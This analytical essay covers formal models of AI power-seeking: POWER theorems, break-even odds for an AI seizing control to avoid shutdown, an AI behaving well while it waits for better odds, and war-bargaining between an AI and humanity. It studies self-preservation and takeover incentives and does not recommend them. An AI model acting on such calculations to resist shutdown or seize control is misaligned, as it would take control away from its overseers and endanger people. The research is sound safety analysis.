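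In a second population, each goal values one of the 10,000 outcomes at 1 and all the others at 0. For 1% of the goals, the valued outcome is already available. The other 99% again gain from power, but now each gains 1, so a loss of less than 1 from seeking power would not outweigh the gain.

| Cost of seeking power | Share in favour, uniform utilities | Share in favour, one valued outcome |
|---|---|---|
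| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 36% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 99% |
| 0.5 | Practically 0% | 99% |

Even goals that rank all the outcomes in the same order can differ this much. Raising every utility in the population with uniform utilities to the thousandth power turns 0.999 into 0.37 and 0.99 into 0.00004. Every agent still ranks the outcomes the same way, and the same 99% of goals gain from power. But good outcomes are now rare, since only one in a thousand is worth more than 0.37. The average gain rises from 0.01 to 0.82, and if seeking power reduces utility by 0.05, 98% of goals favour it instead of 0.6%. A theorem that used only how agents rank these outcomes could not distinguish the two populations.

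The average gain also doesn't show what share of goals benefit from power. Suppose a tenth of goals would gain 0.9 from power and the rest would lose 0.05. The average gain is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the powerful position has more POWER, even though it is worse for 90% of goals. Subtracting 0.1 from every goal's gain would make the average negative, but the same tenth of goals would still benefit from power.

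If gaining power can't leave an agent worse off before the cost is counted, the share of goals that gain more than a cost c is at most the average gain divided by c. With an average gain of 0.0098, for example, a cost of 0.05 removes the incentive to seek power for at least 80% of goals, however their utilities are distributed. In the uniform population, it does so for more than 99%.

### Goals that are easy or hard to please

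In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney uses a similar contrast between goals to prove that no ranking of all possible positions can reliably predict which of two positions a random agent is more likely to choose (Proposition 5). This rules out, for example, a score based on the highest probability an agent could give to each possible event, averaged over all events.

The proof compares two kinds of control over ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can veto one outcome, which gives each of the other nine a 1/9 chance. In the second, it can promote one outcome, which gives that outcome a 3/12 chance and each of the others a 1/12 chance.

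An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0 will choose the veto, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 11/12 from promoting one of the good outcomes. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0 will promote its favourite, which gives it 1/4, compared with 1/9 from the veto. Tarsney's assumptions about random goals allow nearly all agents to be very close to the first kind, or nearly all to be very close to the second, so they don't determine which position more agents will choose.

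He calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible, and "hard to please" if it finds most of them nearly as bad as possible. An easy-to-please agent mainly wants to avoid a few terrible outcomes, while a hard-to-please agent wants to make a few excellent ones more likely.

How much an agent gains from more options depends heavily on how easy it is to please. An agent that values all but one of the 10,000 outcomes at 1 can already get a 1 from the original 100, so the other 9,900 add nothing. Agents that value only one outcome are the hardest to please, and 99% of them gain 1 because the outcome they value is among the 9,900. Easy-to-please agents can still have strong reasons to seek the power to prevent bad outcomes. If one of them faced a 30% chance of its worst outcome, the power to prevent it would be worth 0.3.

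Tarsney thinks his result matters less for agents with a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position. But absolute power is worth no more than 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, so an agent gains at most 1 minus what it expects without that power. An agent that expects 0.99 would gain at most 0.01. Tarsney therefore makes exceptions for agents whose prospects are already very good and for cases where seeking power has large downsides.

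### Diminishing returns and goals that can be satisfied

So far, gaining power has meant having more outcomes to choose from. An agent can also gain power by getting more of a resource, such as money, energy or computing power. How much the agent benefits depends on how quickly the resource's value levels off as the amount grows.

Suppose an agent can have at most 10,000 units of resources, and that its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. The table shows the gain for four kinds of goal, first when the agent's resources increase a hundredfold and then when they double.

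| How utility depends on resources | Gain from 100 to 10,000 units | Gain from 5,000 to 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| In proportion to the square root | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| In proportion to the logarithm (0 at one unit) | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| In proportion up to 100 units, with no value beyond that | 0 | 0 |

More resources are better at every level under each of the first three goals, so counting the goals that favour more resources would not distinguish between them. But a penalty of 0.1 for gaining resources would deter the agent with 5,000 units if it had the goal with logarithmic utility, and would not deter it if it had either of the other two.

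An agent whose goal has a ceiling can still gain from more resources if they make success more certain, as with Bostrom's agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of having counted correctly, and each further check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check is worth 0.09, the next 0.009 and the one after that 0.0009. The gain never reaches zero, but if each check also lost the agent 0.001, it would stop after two.

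Simon proposed in 1956 that agents might "satisfice", which means carrying out any plan whose expected utility passes some threshold. This limits how an agent chooses rather than what it wants. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that satisficing would be safe, since building a powerful agent to pursue the goal is one sure way to pass the threshold. A satisficer doesn't need to seek more power once a modest plan is good enough, but the rule also lets it choose a more ambitious plan that passes.

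The size of the gain also depends on whether the agent can use what it acquires. Turner notes that some sequence of actions would let any of us pick a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that we have the power to win the lottery. In his example, an agent chooses between two rooms. The left room has two easily found exits. The right room has three exits, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. An agent that can find every exit averages 3/4 in the right room and 2/3 in the left. If it can find only the easy exits, it averages 1/2 in the right room and still gets 2/3 in the left.

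### A model of resource gathering

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a formal model of when an agent will take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Some actions require it to allocate particular resources, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

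They call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it never uses up any resources it needs to start and eventually produces new ones. An example is building solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Theorem 1 applies when the agent is indifferent to the state of a region, a cheap lunch is available there, and the plan would use only resources the agent doesn't need elsewhere. At least one of the agent's best strategies then takes resources from the region. The gain can still be zero, because another strategy that leaves the region alone may be just as good.

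Theorem 2 adds the condition that the extra resources would let the agent do strictly better in the other regions, even if only by a billionth. Every optimal strategy then takes resources from the region.

Theorem 3 is more informative about the strength of the incentive, because it covers an agent that does care about the region. Let Δu be the difference in value between the region's best and worst states. If the extra resources would add more than Δu in the other regions, every optimal strategy still takes resources from the region. For example, if Δu is 0.2 and the region's resources would add 0.3 elsewhere, the agent will take resources from the region despite caring about it. If they would add only 0.1, the theorem doesn't settle whether the agent will take them. It still might, since harvesting could do the region little harm. Unlike a count of goals, the theorem compares the gain with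 a competing concern, but it assumes the size of the gain and gives no way to estimate it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region contains the same number of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, and spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, and weights regions differently. If it gives one region a weight of zero, and the others contain at least as many 0s as that region has bits, it will burn all of that region's bits or all but one.

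The model also lets us calculate how much an agent gains by burning a region it doesn't care about. Suppose that region has 100 bits, and that the other regions contain 9,900 bits, all 0s, with equal weights. Without touching the first region, the agent can burn 4,950 of the other bits and use the energy to turn the remaining 4,950 into 1s. Burning the first region as well gives it 100 more units of energy, so it can burn only 4,900 of the other bits and turn the remaining 5,000 into 1s. The gain is 50 out of a possible 5,000, or 1%. Every agent of this kind burns the region, but a penalty worth 2% of the best outcome would deter them all.

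According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, anyone who argues that a superintelligent machine indifferent to people would leave them alone has to argue that the resources where people live wouldn't be worth the effort of acquiring them. They find this implausible, because a square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and the biomass on it holds about 100 million more. They add that the machine wouldn't spare these resources just because there is far more energy elsewhere, since it could take both.

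This is convincing if the harvest only requires energy. The agent then gains whenever the harvest yields more energy than it uses, however little the agent values each joule. The argument is less convincing if the harvest puts what the agent already has at risk. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an agent that could collect the rest, and that values energy in proportion to the amount, would add less than a billionth to its total by taking Earth's share. A very small chance of losing everything else could outweigh that gain.

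### Delay and discounting

Acquiring power often means giving up something now for a benefit later, so the gain also depends on how much an agent discounts the future. In another of Turner's examples, one position offers an immediate choice between two places, and another offers a choice among three after a step of waiting. When rewards are uniformly distributed, the second position has more POWER only if the discount factor γ is above 2/3. The threshold is lower when high rewards are rarer. Squaring the rewards, for example, lowers it to 0.625.

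The discount factor, γ, matters much more when an agent already has good options. Suppose an agent can either receive a reward of 0.99 at every step, or receive nothing for k steps and then 1 at every step afterward. Waiting gives it γ^k times as much as receiving 1 from the start, so waiting is worthwhile only if γ^k is above 0.99. With a γ of 0.98, the agent won't wait even one step. With a γ of 0.999 it will wait up to 10 steps, and with 0.9999 up to 100. An agent that would get nothing without power will wait any length of time, whatever its discount factor.

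The theorems of Turner and colleagues about average long-run reward ignore these temporary losses of reward. If only the long-run average matters, an agent will accept any finite delay for a permanent improvement of any size, so a gain of a billionth is enough to justify a million years of preparation. An agent that discounts future reward at all will accept a delay only if the improvement is large enough to make up for it.

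Discounting is different from being unable to plan far ahead. In a discussion under *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner accepted that gaining power is a good rule of thumb for an agent that can calculate only a few steps ahead. Such an agent doesn't know which route leads to its goal, so it benefits from keeping several open. An agent that can see the whole route has less reason to take a detour to gain options it won't use.

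### Simulations on grids

Harris and Suo (2022) calculated POWER for simulated agents on grids and in mazes. At each step an agent could stay put or move to a neighbouring cell. They gave every cell an independent random reward between 0 and 1, worked out the best policy for each set of rewards, and averaged the results over many sets.

On a three-by-three grid, POWER was highest in the centre, where every other cell is at most two steps away. In a maze, agents that cared almost entirely about the next step (with a γ of 0.01) had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. For far-sighted agents (with a γ of 0.99), POWER was concentrated around a few cells near the middle. The researchers found the same shift on an irregular grid of 220 cells, and took it as a hint that far-sighted agents might compete for a small number of valuable positions.

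These positions are not necessarily worth more to far-sighted agents. In the animation of the maze, Harris and Suo set the colours by the highest and lowest POWER in each frame, so even a small difference can look dramatic. On the small grid, a very short-sighted agent has three choices in a corner and five in the centre, so its POWER is 3/4 in a corner and 5/6 in the centre, a difference of 0.08. A very patient agent can walk to the best of the nine cells from anywhere, so its POWER is close to 9/10 everywhere. With a γ of 0.99, starting in a corner instead of the centre lowers its POWER by at most about 0.02, because it can reach the centre in two steps.

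The difference is small because every move on this grid is reversible. If one move led to a shutdown state that the agent could never leave, shutdown would have a POWER of only 1/2, and a very patient agent would gain 0.4 on average by avoiding it. With independent uniform rewards, 90% of goals would favour staying active, and 85% still would if staying active reduced the agent's reward by 0.05. In the choice between 100 outcomes and 10,000, the same penalty reduces the share of goals that favour the larger set from 99% to 0.6%. On these assumptions, the incentive to keep some options is much stronger than the incentive to gain more when the agent already has many.

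Harris and Suo then placed two agents on the same grid, one representing a human and the other an AI system. For each pair of goals, the simulated human learned its best policy as if it were alone. They then fixed that policy and let the simulated AI learn its best response, to represent a system that learns much faster than people do. They calculated both agents' POWER for each of the 81 combinations of positions on the three-by-three grid.

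When the two agents had identical goals, the human's POWER was highest with both in the centre. When their goals were independent, it was highest with the human in the centre and the AI in a corner, where the AI had the fewest options. Harris and Suo concluded that agents with unrelated final goals tend to compete over instrumental ones and described the results as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence.

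The conflict depends partly on the rewards, which gave each agent random preferences about the positions of both agents, so the human usually cared where the AI stood. In a later simulation, the AI valued being able to trap the human in a dead-end corridor, but it valued keeping its own options open more. To trap the human, it would have had to stand at the entrance, which would have limited its own movements.

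These results are averages over goals, so they don't show how many goals would be better served by a more powerful position, or how large a drawback would outweigh that advantage. The simulations do calculate a value for each sampled goal before averaging, and Gladstone AI, the company where Harris and Suo did the work, has published the code as POWERplay. Someone could use the code to find the share of goals for which the more powerful position is still better at each size of drawback.

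## Decision models with failure, costs and alternatives

The calculations so far assume that attempts to gain power succeed. Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* includes the possibility of failure in one short example. An agent can either move to a modest position for certain or gamble on a more powerful one, with a probability *p* of getting an outcome it likes less. Any agent that would do better in the more powerful position will take the gamble when *p* is small enough.

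In the triangle example, where every goal gained only a millionth of its utility range, *p* would have to be tiny. If an agent values its middle outcome halfway between the other two, and failure would bring the worst one, it will accept a failure risk of up to about two in a million.

Tarsney leaves open how likely agents are to take such gambles when failure is expensive, because the answer requires well-motivated assumptions about where their goals come from and what an attempt would put at risk. (He adds that the exact figure is in a sense beside the point, since a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.)

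### The break-even chance of success

Let S be the value of a successful attempt to gain power, F the value of a failed one, and N the value of the best alternative, all measured by the agent's own goal. If the chance of success is q, the attempt has an expected utility of qS + (1 − q)F. As long as success is better than failure, this is higher than N when

q > (N − F)/(S − F)

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of success. It equals what the agent would lose by failing, divided by the difference in value between success and failure.

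For example, an agent that values success at 10, failure at 0 and the best alternative at 6 needs a chance of success above 60%. Multiplying these values by 12 and adding 5 gives 125, 5 and 77. The alternative is now 72 above failure and success is 120 above failure, and 72/120 is still 60%. The 5 cancels when we subtract and the 12 cancels when we divide, so the choice of utility scale doesn't change the required chance.

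An attempt may also have a cost k that the agent pays whether or not it succeeds, such as effort or resources. The condition becomes

q > (N + k − F)/(S − F)

In the same example, a cost of 2 raises the break-even chance of success from 60% to 80%, and a cost of 4 raises it to 100%. Even certain success would gain the agent only 4 before subtracting the cost, so the attempt is never worthwhile at a cost of 4 or more. In general, it is never worthwhile if the cost k is at least S − N, the gain from success.

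An agent may try for a small gain if it would also lose little by failing. Suppose success is worth 1, the alternative 0.99 and failure 0.98. The agent will try whenever its chance of success is above 50%, because it stands to gain or lose the same 0.01. Asking for more computing time is often like this, since the worst likely result is a refusal, but a failed attempt to take control of a country could leave the agent much worse off.

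### Two families of goals that need very different odds

In the earlier choice between 100 outcomes and 10,000, 99% of goals gained from power, both in the population with uniform utilities and in the one where each goal valued a single outcome. The break-even chances for these two populations are very different.

With uniform utilities, the best of the 100 original outcomes is worth 0.9901 on average and the best of the 10,000 is worth 0.9999. If failure leaves the agent with an outcome it did not choose, worth 0.5 on average, then at these average values the attempt breaks even when its chance of success is (0.9901 − 0.5)/(0.9999 − 0.5), or about 98%. If making the attempt also lowered utility by 0.01, it would not be worthwhile even if success were certain.

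In the population with one valued outcome, 99% of agents get nothing without power. If they also get nothing when they seek power and fail, N and F are both 0, so any chance of success above zero makes seeking power worthwhile. With a cost of 0.05, they need a chance above 5%.

We can also calculate what share of each population would try at a given chance of success, q. With uniform utilities, an agent tries if all 100 of its original outcomes are worth less than about 0.5 + q/2.

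| Chance of success | Share that try, uniform utilities | Share that try, one valued outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 99% |
| 99% | 60% | 99% |
| 98% | 36% | 99% |
| 95% | 8% | 99% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 99% |
| 50% | Practically 0% | 99% |

A 2% risk of losing about 0.5 lowers expected utility by 0.01, so it deters as many agents as the earlier cost of 0.01 did. This is a small version of the calculation that Tarsney leaves open. The answer depends almost entirely on the choice of population, which can change the share of goals that favour an attempt with a 90% chance of success from hardly any to nearly all.

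### When the alternative may end in shutdown

An agent that doesn't seek power may still face risks, and these lower N. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates how large a cost an agent would accept to remove one such risk. The agent receives one unit of reward per step while it is running. At each step, people shut it down with probability p, and it gets nothing after that. The agent can instead spend one step seizing control, at a cost C. This always succeeds and permanently removes the threat of shutdown.

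With a discount factor of γ, staying under human control is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and seizing control is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C. The highest cost at which seizing control still pays is therefore

C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

If γ is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, control is worth 99, before subtracting what the agent gives up to seize it, and cooperation is worth 50.25. The agent would give up as much as 48.75 steps' worth of reward to seize control. With a γ of 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, it would give up at most 3.74. With a γ of 0.5 and a 50% chance of shutdown, it wouldn't seize control even if it lost only one step's reward by doing so, because it cares too little about the future.

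Saklakov also argues from the theorems of Turner and colleagues that a misaligned agent will want to avoid shutdown "at virtually any cost". His own formula gives a more moderate result, since it sets a definite limit on that cost for each combination of patience and risk.

The assumption that a takeover always succeeds makes this limit too high for an agent that might fail. If a failed attempt leads to immediate shutdown and there are no other costs, F is 0 and the break-even chance is simply N/S:

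| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 58% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 51% |
| 0.9999 | 1% | 1% |

Reducing the chance of shutdown makes cooperation more attractive, so the agent needs better odds of success to rebel. A more patient agent would rebel at lower odds. The most patient agent in the table would try with only a 1% chance of success, because cooperation gives it about 100 steps of reward before shutdown, while control is worth about 10,000. This result depends on a goal that the agent can keep pursuing indefinitely. An agent that wanted to finish a task in the next 20 steps would gain little from staying in control after that.

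Saklakov counts an incentive as significant only if the gain is at least 5% of the value of cooperating, mainly to allow for errors in estimating the agent's payoffs. This standard is modest, since an agent that just meets it needs a chance of success above 95% to do better than by cooperating, if failure means shutdown and there are no other costs.

### Satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure

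The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed a similar framework in a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* He thinks that people too often argue from *some* incentive to seek power to the conclusion that an AI system will seek it, and includes his own earlier work in the criticism. He compares an agent's best plan for "going rogue" with its best alternative, using four factors that correspond to the terms in the formula:

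| Factor | Meaning | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How good the best alternative is for the agent | N |
| Ambition | How much the agent values the power it would get | S |
| Inhibition | How much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power | k, or a deduction from S if it applies only to successful attempts |
| Failure aversion | How much it dislikes trying and failing | F, which is lower when the aversion is stronger |

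The chance of success is q, which an earlier version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), listed as a fifth factor.

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a roughly even chance of succeeding. If she succeeds, she will have to give up her normal life and live abroad under a false identity. She would have to lie and steal along the way. If she fails, she might not get into the system at all, or the company or the police might catch her.

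He gives no utilities, so these are invented. Suppose prison is worth 0 and the best life she can imagine is worth 100. Being rich and on the run is worth 80. Keeping her job is worth 70 if she likes it and 40 if she hates it. Half of the failures go undetected and leave her in her job, and the other half end in prison, so F is 35 if she likes the job and 20 if she hates it.

| Cost of lying and stealing, in her own eyes | Break-even chance if she likes her job | Break-even chance if she hates it |
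|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 33% |
| 5 | 89% | 42% |
| 15 | No chance is high enough | 58% |

If the theft is as likely to fail as to succeed, she steals only if she hates her job and has few scruples. But the money is better than the job in every case, so she would always gain by stealing if we ignored her scruples and the chance of failure.

Carlsmith draws a practical lesson from examples like this. People prevent crime both by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it's wrong, and he expects AI safety to need a similar mixture of controlling a system's options and shaping its motives. Another method is to raise N. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AI systems the inexpensive things they turn out to want. The essay accepts that this stops being enough once such systems are vastly more powerful than humanity.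 As the chance of success approaches 100%, F drops out of the comparison and the agent will try whenever S is greater than N + k. (This is one reason why many arguments for catastrophe assume a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one agent to take control of the world.)

The value of success depends on the kind of power available. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith points out that someone might like to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom, but not if the only way to take it is to destroy it with nuclear weapons. The best alternative to seeking power may also include things that the attempt would interrupt. He imagines a person who wants to make one paperclip and spend the next week with their family. Taking over the world would let them check the paperclip again and again, but it would take them away from home for a month.

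Even an agent that cares only about the paperclip might decide against a takeover. Carlsmith suggests that a 1% risk of having the paperclip destroyed would make a takeover look less appealing. If having the paperclip is worth 1 and not having it is worth 0, then N, the value of not attempting a takeover, is the agent's confidence that it has already succeeded. An agent that is 99.9% sure needs a 99.9% chance of a successful takeover, so a 1% risk deters it. The same risk doesn't deter an agent that is only 90% sure.

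In a comment under that essay, Matthew Barnett objected that a takeover could be easy and still not be rational. An AI system could sell its labour and legally buy an enormous number of paperclips, so taking over the world might leave it with one paperclip fewer. In the formula, N + k would then be greater than S, and a takeover would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. How good the legal route is for a powerful system depends largely on how other agents would respond to it.

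Carlsmith lists several limits of his framework. The stress and effort of a theft count against stealing, though people wouldn't normally call them inhibitions. An agent could also find the means attractive or the power itself unpleasant. These cases only change the size or sign of a term in the formula. But some motives concern the whole choice, as when someone turns down an option because choosing it would be greedy, and these don't fit easily into a formula that values each result separately.

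### Risk aversion

An agent is risk-averse in resources if each additional unit is worth less to it than the one before. Such an agent might prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Expected utility already accounts for this risk aversion, because the diminishing value of resources brings N closer to S, so the break-even formula needs no extra term for it.

Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon discussed this kind of risk aversion in a 2011 conference talk, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* (MIRI 2014). Shulman argues that many different goals would lead to it, with a narrow class of exceptions. He says agents with most goals would want more resources, but would also choose a credible offer of cooperation over conflict unless they were very likely to win.

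Salamon's *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique* describes agents that want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If a trillionth of the universe is enough to reach the maximum, the agent prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of getting everything, and it breaks even only when the chance is 100%. If reaching the maximum would take the whole universe, a trillionth is worth only a trillionth as much, so an agent that gets nothing from failure breaks even at a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

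When the maximum is far larger than the known universe could hold, the agent might stake everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it access to vastly more. Salamon suggests that this agent may be fairly risk-averse too, since having twice as much of the universe wouldn't make it twice as good at physics experiments. She concludes that the drive for resources described by Omohundro is "general, but it's sublinear", and so weaker than one might expect.

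Her conclusion is plausible for goals with a low ceiling. For very large goals, it depends on whether the agent takes the unknown physics seriously and how quickly experiments stop benefiting from more resources. In the talk, she doesn't estimate how many goals are exceptions, and those exceptions can create extremely strong incentives to seek power.

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, puts numbers on the difference. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and gets nothing if it fails. If it values resources in proportion to the amount, only an alternative worth more than half the universe will deter it. The report compares it with a system whose utility from wealth of w dollars is

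u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

This system's utility never exceeds 1, however rich it becomes. It gets half of that from about $69, so it prefers a guaranteed $70 to a 50% chance at the universe. If it thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will pay, it needs an offer of about $394. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, it needs $3.94 million, which is still far less than half the universe.

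A system this risk-averse cares very little about the size of the prize. It mostly compares how likely each option is to give it a moderate amount. If it had a 52% chance of a successful takeover and a 51% chance of receiving the payment, no offer would be large enough to dissuade it. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that the method fails for systems that are nearly certain to succeed. An agent that expects people to shut it down may also find rebellion the safer choice. If cooperation gives it only a 60% chance of getting anything, it will rebel when its chance of success is above 60%.

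Too much risk aversion can also encourage a smaller kind of power-seeking. A system with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01 would rather take a 51% chance of $394 than try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. A much more risk-averse system would steal the $10, because it is satisfied with very little and theft is the surest way to get it.

*Risk-Averse AIs* considers two further ways in which risk aversion could favour a takeover. A risk-averse agent cares a lot about avoiding very bad outcomes, and controlling the world would help it prevent them. It also dislikes unpredictability. Spending a small wage on its goals may have very unpredictable long-run effects, and a successful takeover could reduce that uncertainty. The paper replies that the agent could use its pay to soften the worst outcomes, which it values nearly as much as preventing them, and that slightly higher pay would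 outweigh the unpredictability. The first reply depends on the agent still being able to receive and spend its wages when things go badly wrong.

### Dislike of the means, and of power itself

An inhibition can be a finite cost or an absolute prohibition. The employee's was finite, so she would have lied and stolen for a large enough prize. Saklakov represents an aligned agent by making the cost of confrontation larger than any possible gain, so the agent never confronts anyone, however good its odds. In either case, the relevant cost is that of the route to power the agent dislikes least. An agent that refuses to lie but doesn't mind hacking can still gain power if hacking alone is enough.

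Some agents might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Tarsney accepts that if such aversions can be arbitrarily strong, no goal is absolutely convergent, because we could never be certain that an agent would choose the more powerful position. But he doubts that they would undermine the weaker grades of convergence. He thinks it natural to suppose that, if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion is exactly as likely as an attraction. The two would then cancel out, and the usefulness of power would still make agents more likely to choose it than not.

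This reply supports the claim that power-seeking is prevalent only if "prevalent" means "more than half". Suppose every goal gains 0.01 from power, and each agent also has an attitude to power that adds between −0.1 and 0.1 to that gain, with every value in the range equally likely. An agent will seek power unless its attitude is below −0.01, so 55% of agents will seek it instead of 100%. If every goal gained 0.09, the share would be 95%. The weaker the incentive, the closer these attitudes bring the share to 50%.

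The symmetry between aversion and attraction also holds only if we have no reason to think either is more likely. Developers try to train AI systems not to deceive people or break into computers, and if this works at all, it makes aversion more likely. Tarsney acknowledges that real systems may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power. But training could also have the opposite effect. Carlsmith notes that a system might come to value power for its own sake after often finding it useful.

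### Waiting for better odds

In Saklakov's model, an agent should seize control immediately or never. It faces the same choice at every step, so waiting only adds to the risk of being shut down first. He notes that this changes if waiting would raise the chance of success or lower the cost, for instance because the agent is becoming more capable.

When the odds are improving, the best alternative to trying to gain power now may be to try later. Consider an agent that values a single outcome it can't get without power, and that loses nothing by failing. If it has only one opportunity, any chance of success is enough reason to try. But suppose its chance is 10% today and will be 50% in a year, with a 30% risk that people shut it down or retrain it before then. Waiting gives it a 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% chance of success, so it waits. It would try today only if its chance today were above 35%, or if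 the risk of losing its later opportunity were above 80%.

Waiting is even easier for an agent that is nearly satisfied. With uniform utilities and a failure worth 0.5, the average agent does better to keep an outcome worth 0.99 until its chance of success rises above 98%. The nearly satisfied agent would therefore behave well for now because it has little to gain, and the other agent would do so because it expects better odds later. Someone who saw only their behaviour during that year couldn't tell which agent had the stronger incentive.

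## Models of conflict and agreement

In the break-even formula, N, the value of the best alternative to seeking power, is a fixed number. But when an AI system deals with people, N depends on what they offer the system and whether it believes them. Their offers depend on what they think the system could take by force.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applied this to AI systems that might be able to defeat humanity but couldn't be confident of it. He argued that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in these systems than in a very powerful one, because a takeover is less likely to succeed and the system is therefore more inclined to cooperate. He suggested that if nobody can build robustly safe systems, people could still build ones whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and could commit themselves to narrowing the gap between what a system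 gets by cooperating and what it would get by winning.

### The bargaining range

The standard model of the choice between conflict and agreement comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. Both sides would be better off agreeing on a division beforehand.

The two sides could be an AI system and humanity instead of two states, with everything in dispute worth 1 to each. If they fight, the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning, and the winner takes everything. Fighting itself makes the AI worse off by 0.1 and humanity by 0.2.

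Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to the AI, so it prefers any share above 0.5. Fighting is worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to humans, so they prefer any division that gives the AI less than 0.8. Therefore, any division that gives the AI between 0.5 and 0.8 is better for both than fighting.

If the AI would win a war with probability p, and the war would do damage worth a to the AI and b to humans, the bargaining range runs from p − a to p + b. Its width is a + b, so the range is wider when war is more destructive. Changing p shifts the range without changing its width, unless one end reaches 0 or 1. For example, if p − a is 0.5, the AI would gain 0.5 by fighting if humans offered it nothing, but lose 0.1 by fighting if they offered it 0.6.

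Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble with the stakes. For an AI, this depends on how its goal values a partial share. The table keeps the same odds and costs, and sets the value of having everything at 1:

| How the AI values its share | Smallest share it would accept instead of fighting |
|---|---|
| In proportion up to 0.1% of the total, with no value beyond that | 0.05% |
| In proportion to the square root | 25% |
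| In proportion | 50% |
| In proportion to the fourth power | 84% |
| Only having everything counts | 100% |

All five AIs would fight if humans offered them nothing. If humans offered 60%, the first three would accept and the last two would fight. Humans would rather fight than give up more than 80%, so no division that humans would accept satisfies either of the last two.

The first two rows show why people are interested in AI systems that are risk-averse or satisfied with little, which the Forethought and Redwood Research proposals aim to create or use. An AI like the one in the first row can have the same chance of winning a war as the others and still settle for almost nothing.

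### Hidden information

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and humans put it at 0.4. The AI will then accept no less than 0.8, and humans will concede at most 0.6. With these costs, no agreement is possible once the two estimates differ by more than 0.3.

Fearon points out that disagreement alone doesn't explain a war, because the two sides could compare what they know. But each side has a reason to bluff. Suppose humans can make one offer to an AI whose chance of winning is either 0.6 or 0.3, and only the AI knows which. To accept peace, the stronger AI needs a share of at least 0.5 and the weaker one needs at least 0.2. An offer of 0.5 avoids war in either case and leaves humans with 0.5. An offer of 0.2 leaves them with 0.8 if the AI is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.2 to them if it is strong. If humans are 70% sure that the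 AI is weak, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 to them, which is more than 0.5, so they make it and accept a 30% chance of war.

A strong AI can't solve this by announcing its strength, since a weak one would make the same announcement. Proving its strength might use up the advantage. In Fearon's example, Russian leaders in 1904 were almost certain they would beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even, partly because Japan had much better intelligence. Japan couldn't explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. Similarly, an AI that demonstrated how it could break into a power grid would show people which weaknesses to fix.

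Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that such failures are especially likely between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power, because benchmark scores don't show how likely a system is to win a war, there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and people can't easily inspect how a trained system will pursue its goals. He accepts that both sides could find the outcome equally hard to predict and still agree on the odds. But he expects them to analyse evidence differently, and thinks many people will be overconfident because they see AI systems as docile tools. His remedies include measuring dangerous capabilities better, researching how AI systems work internally, and running war games.

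### Promises that power shifts undermine

Bargaining can also fail when both sides have complete information. Suppose there are two periods, each with a stake worth 1, and a war in the first period decides who gets both stakes. The AI has a 20% chance of winning a war in the first period and would have an 80% chance in the second. The costs of war are still 0.1 and 0.2.

If humans attack now, they can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4, and the AI can expect 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. If they wait, the AI can get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting in the second period, so it won't accept less than that.

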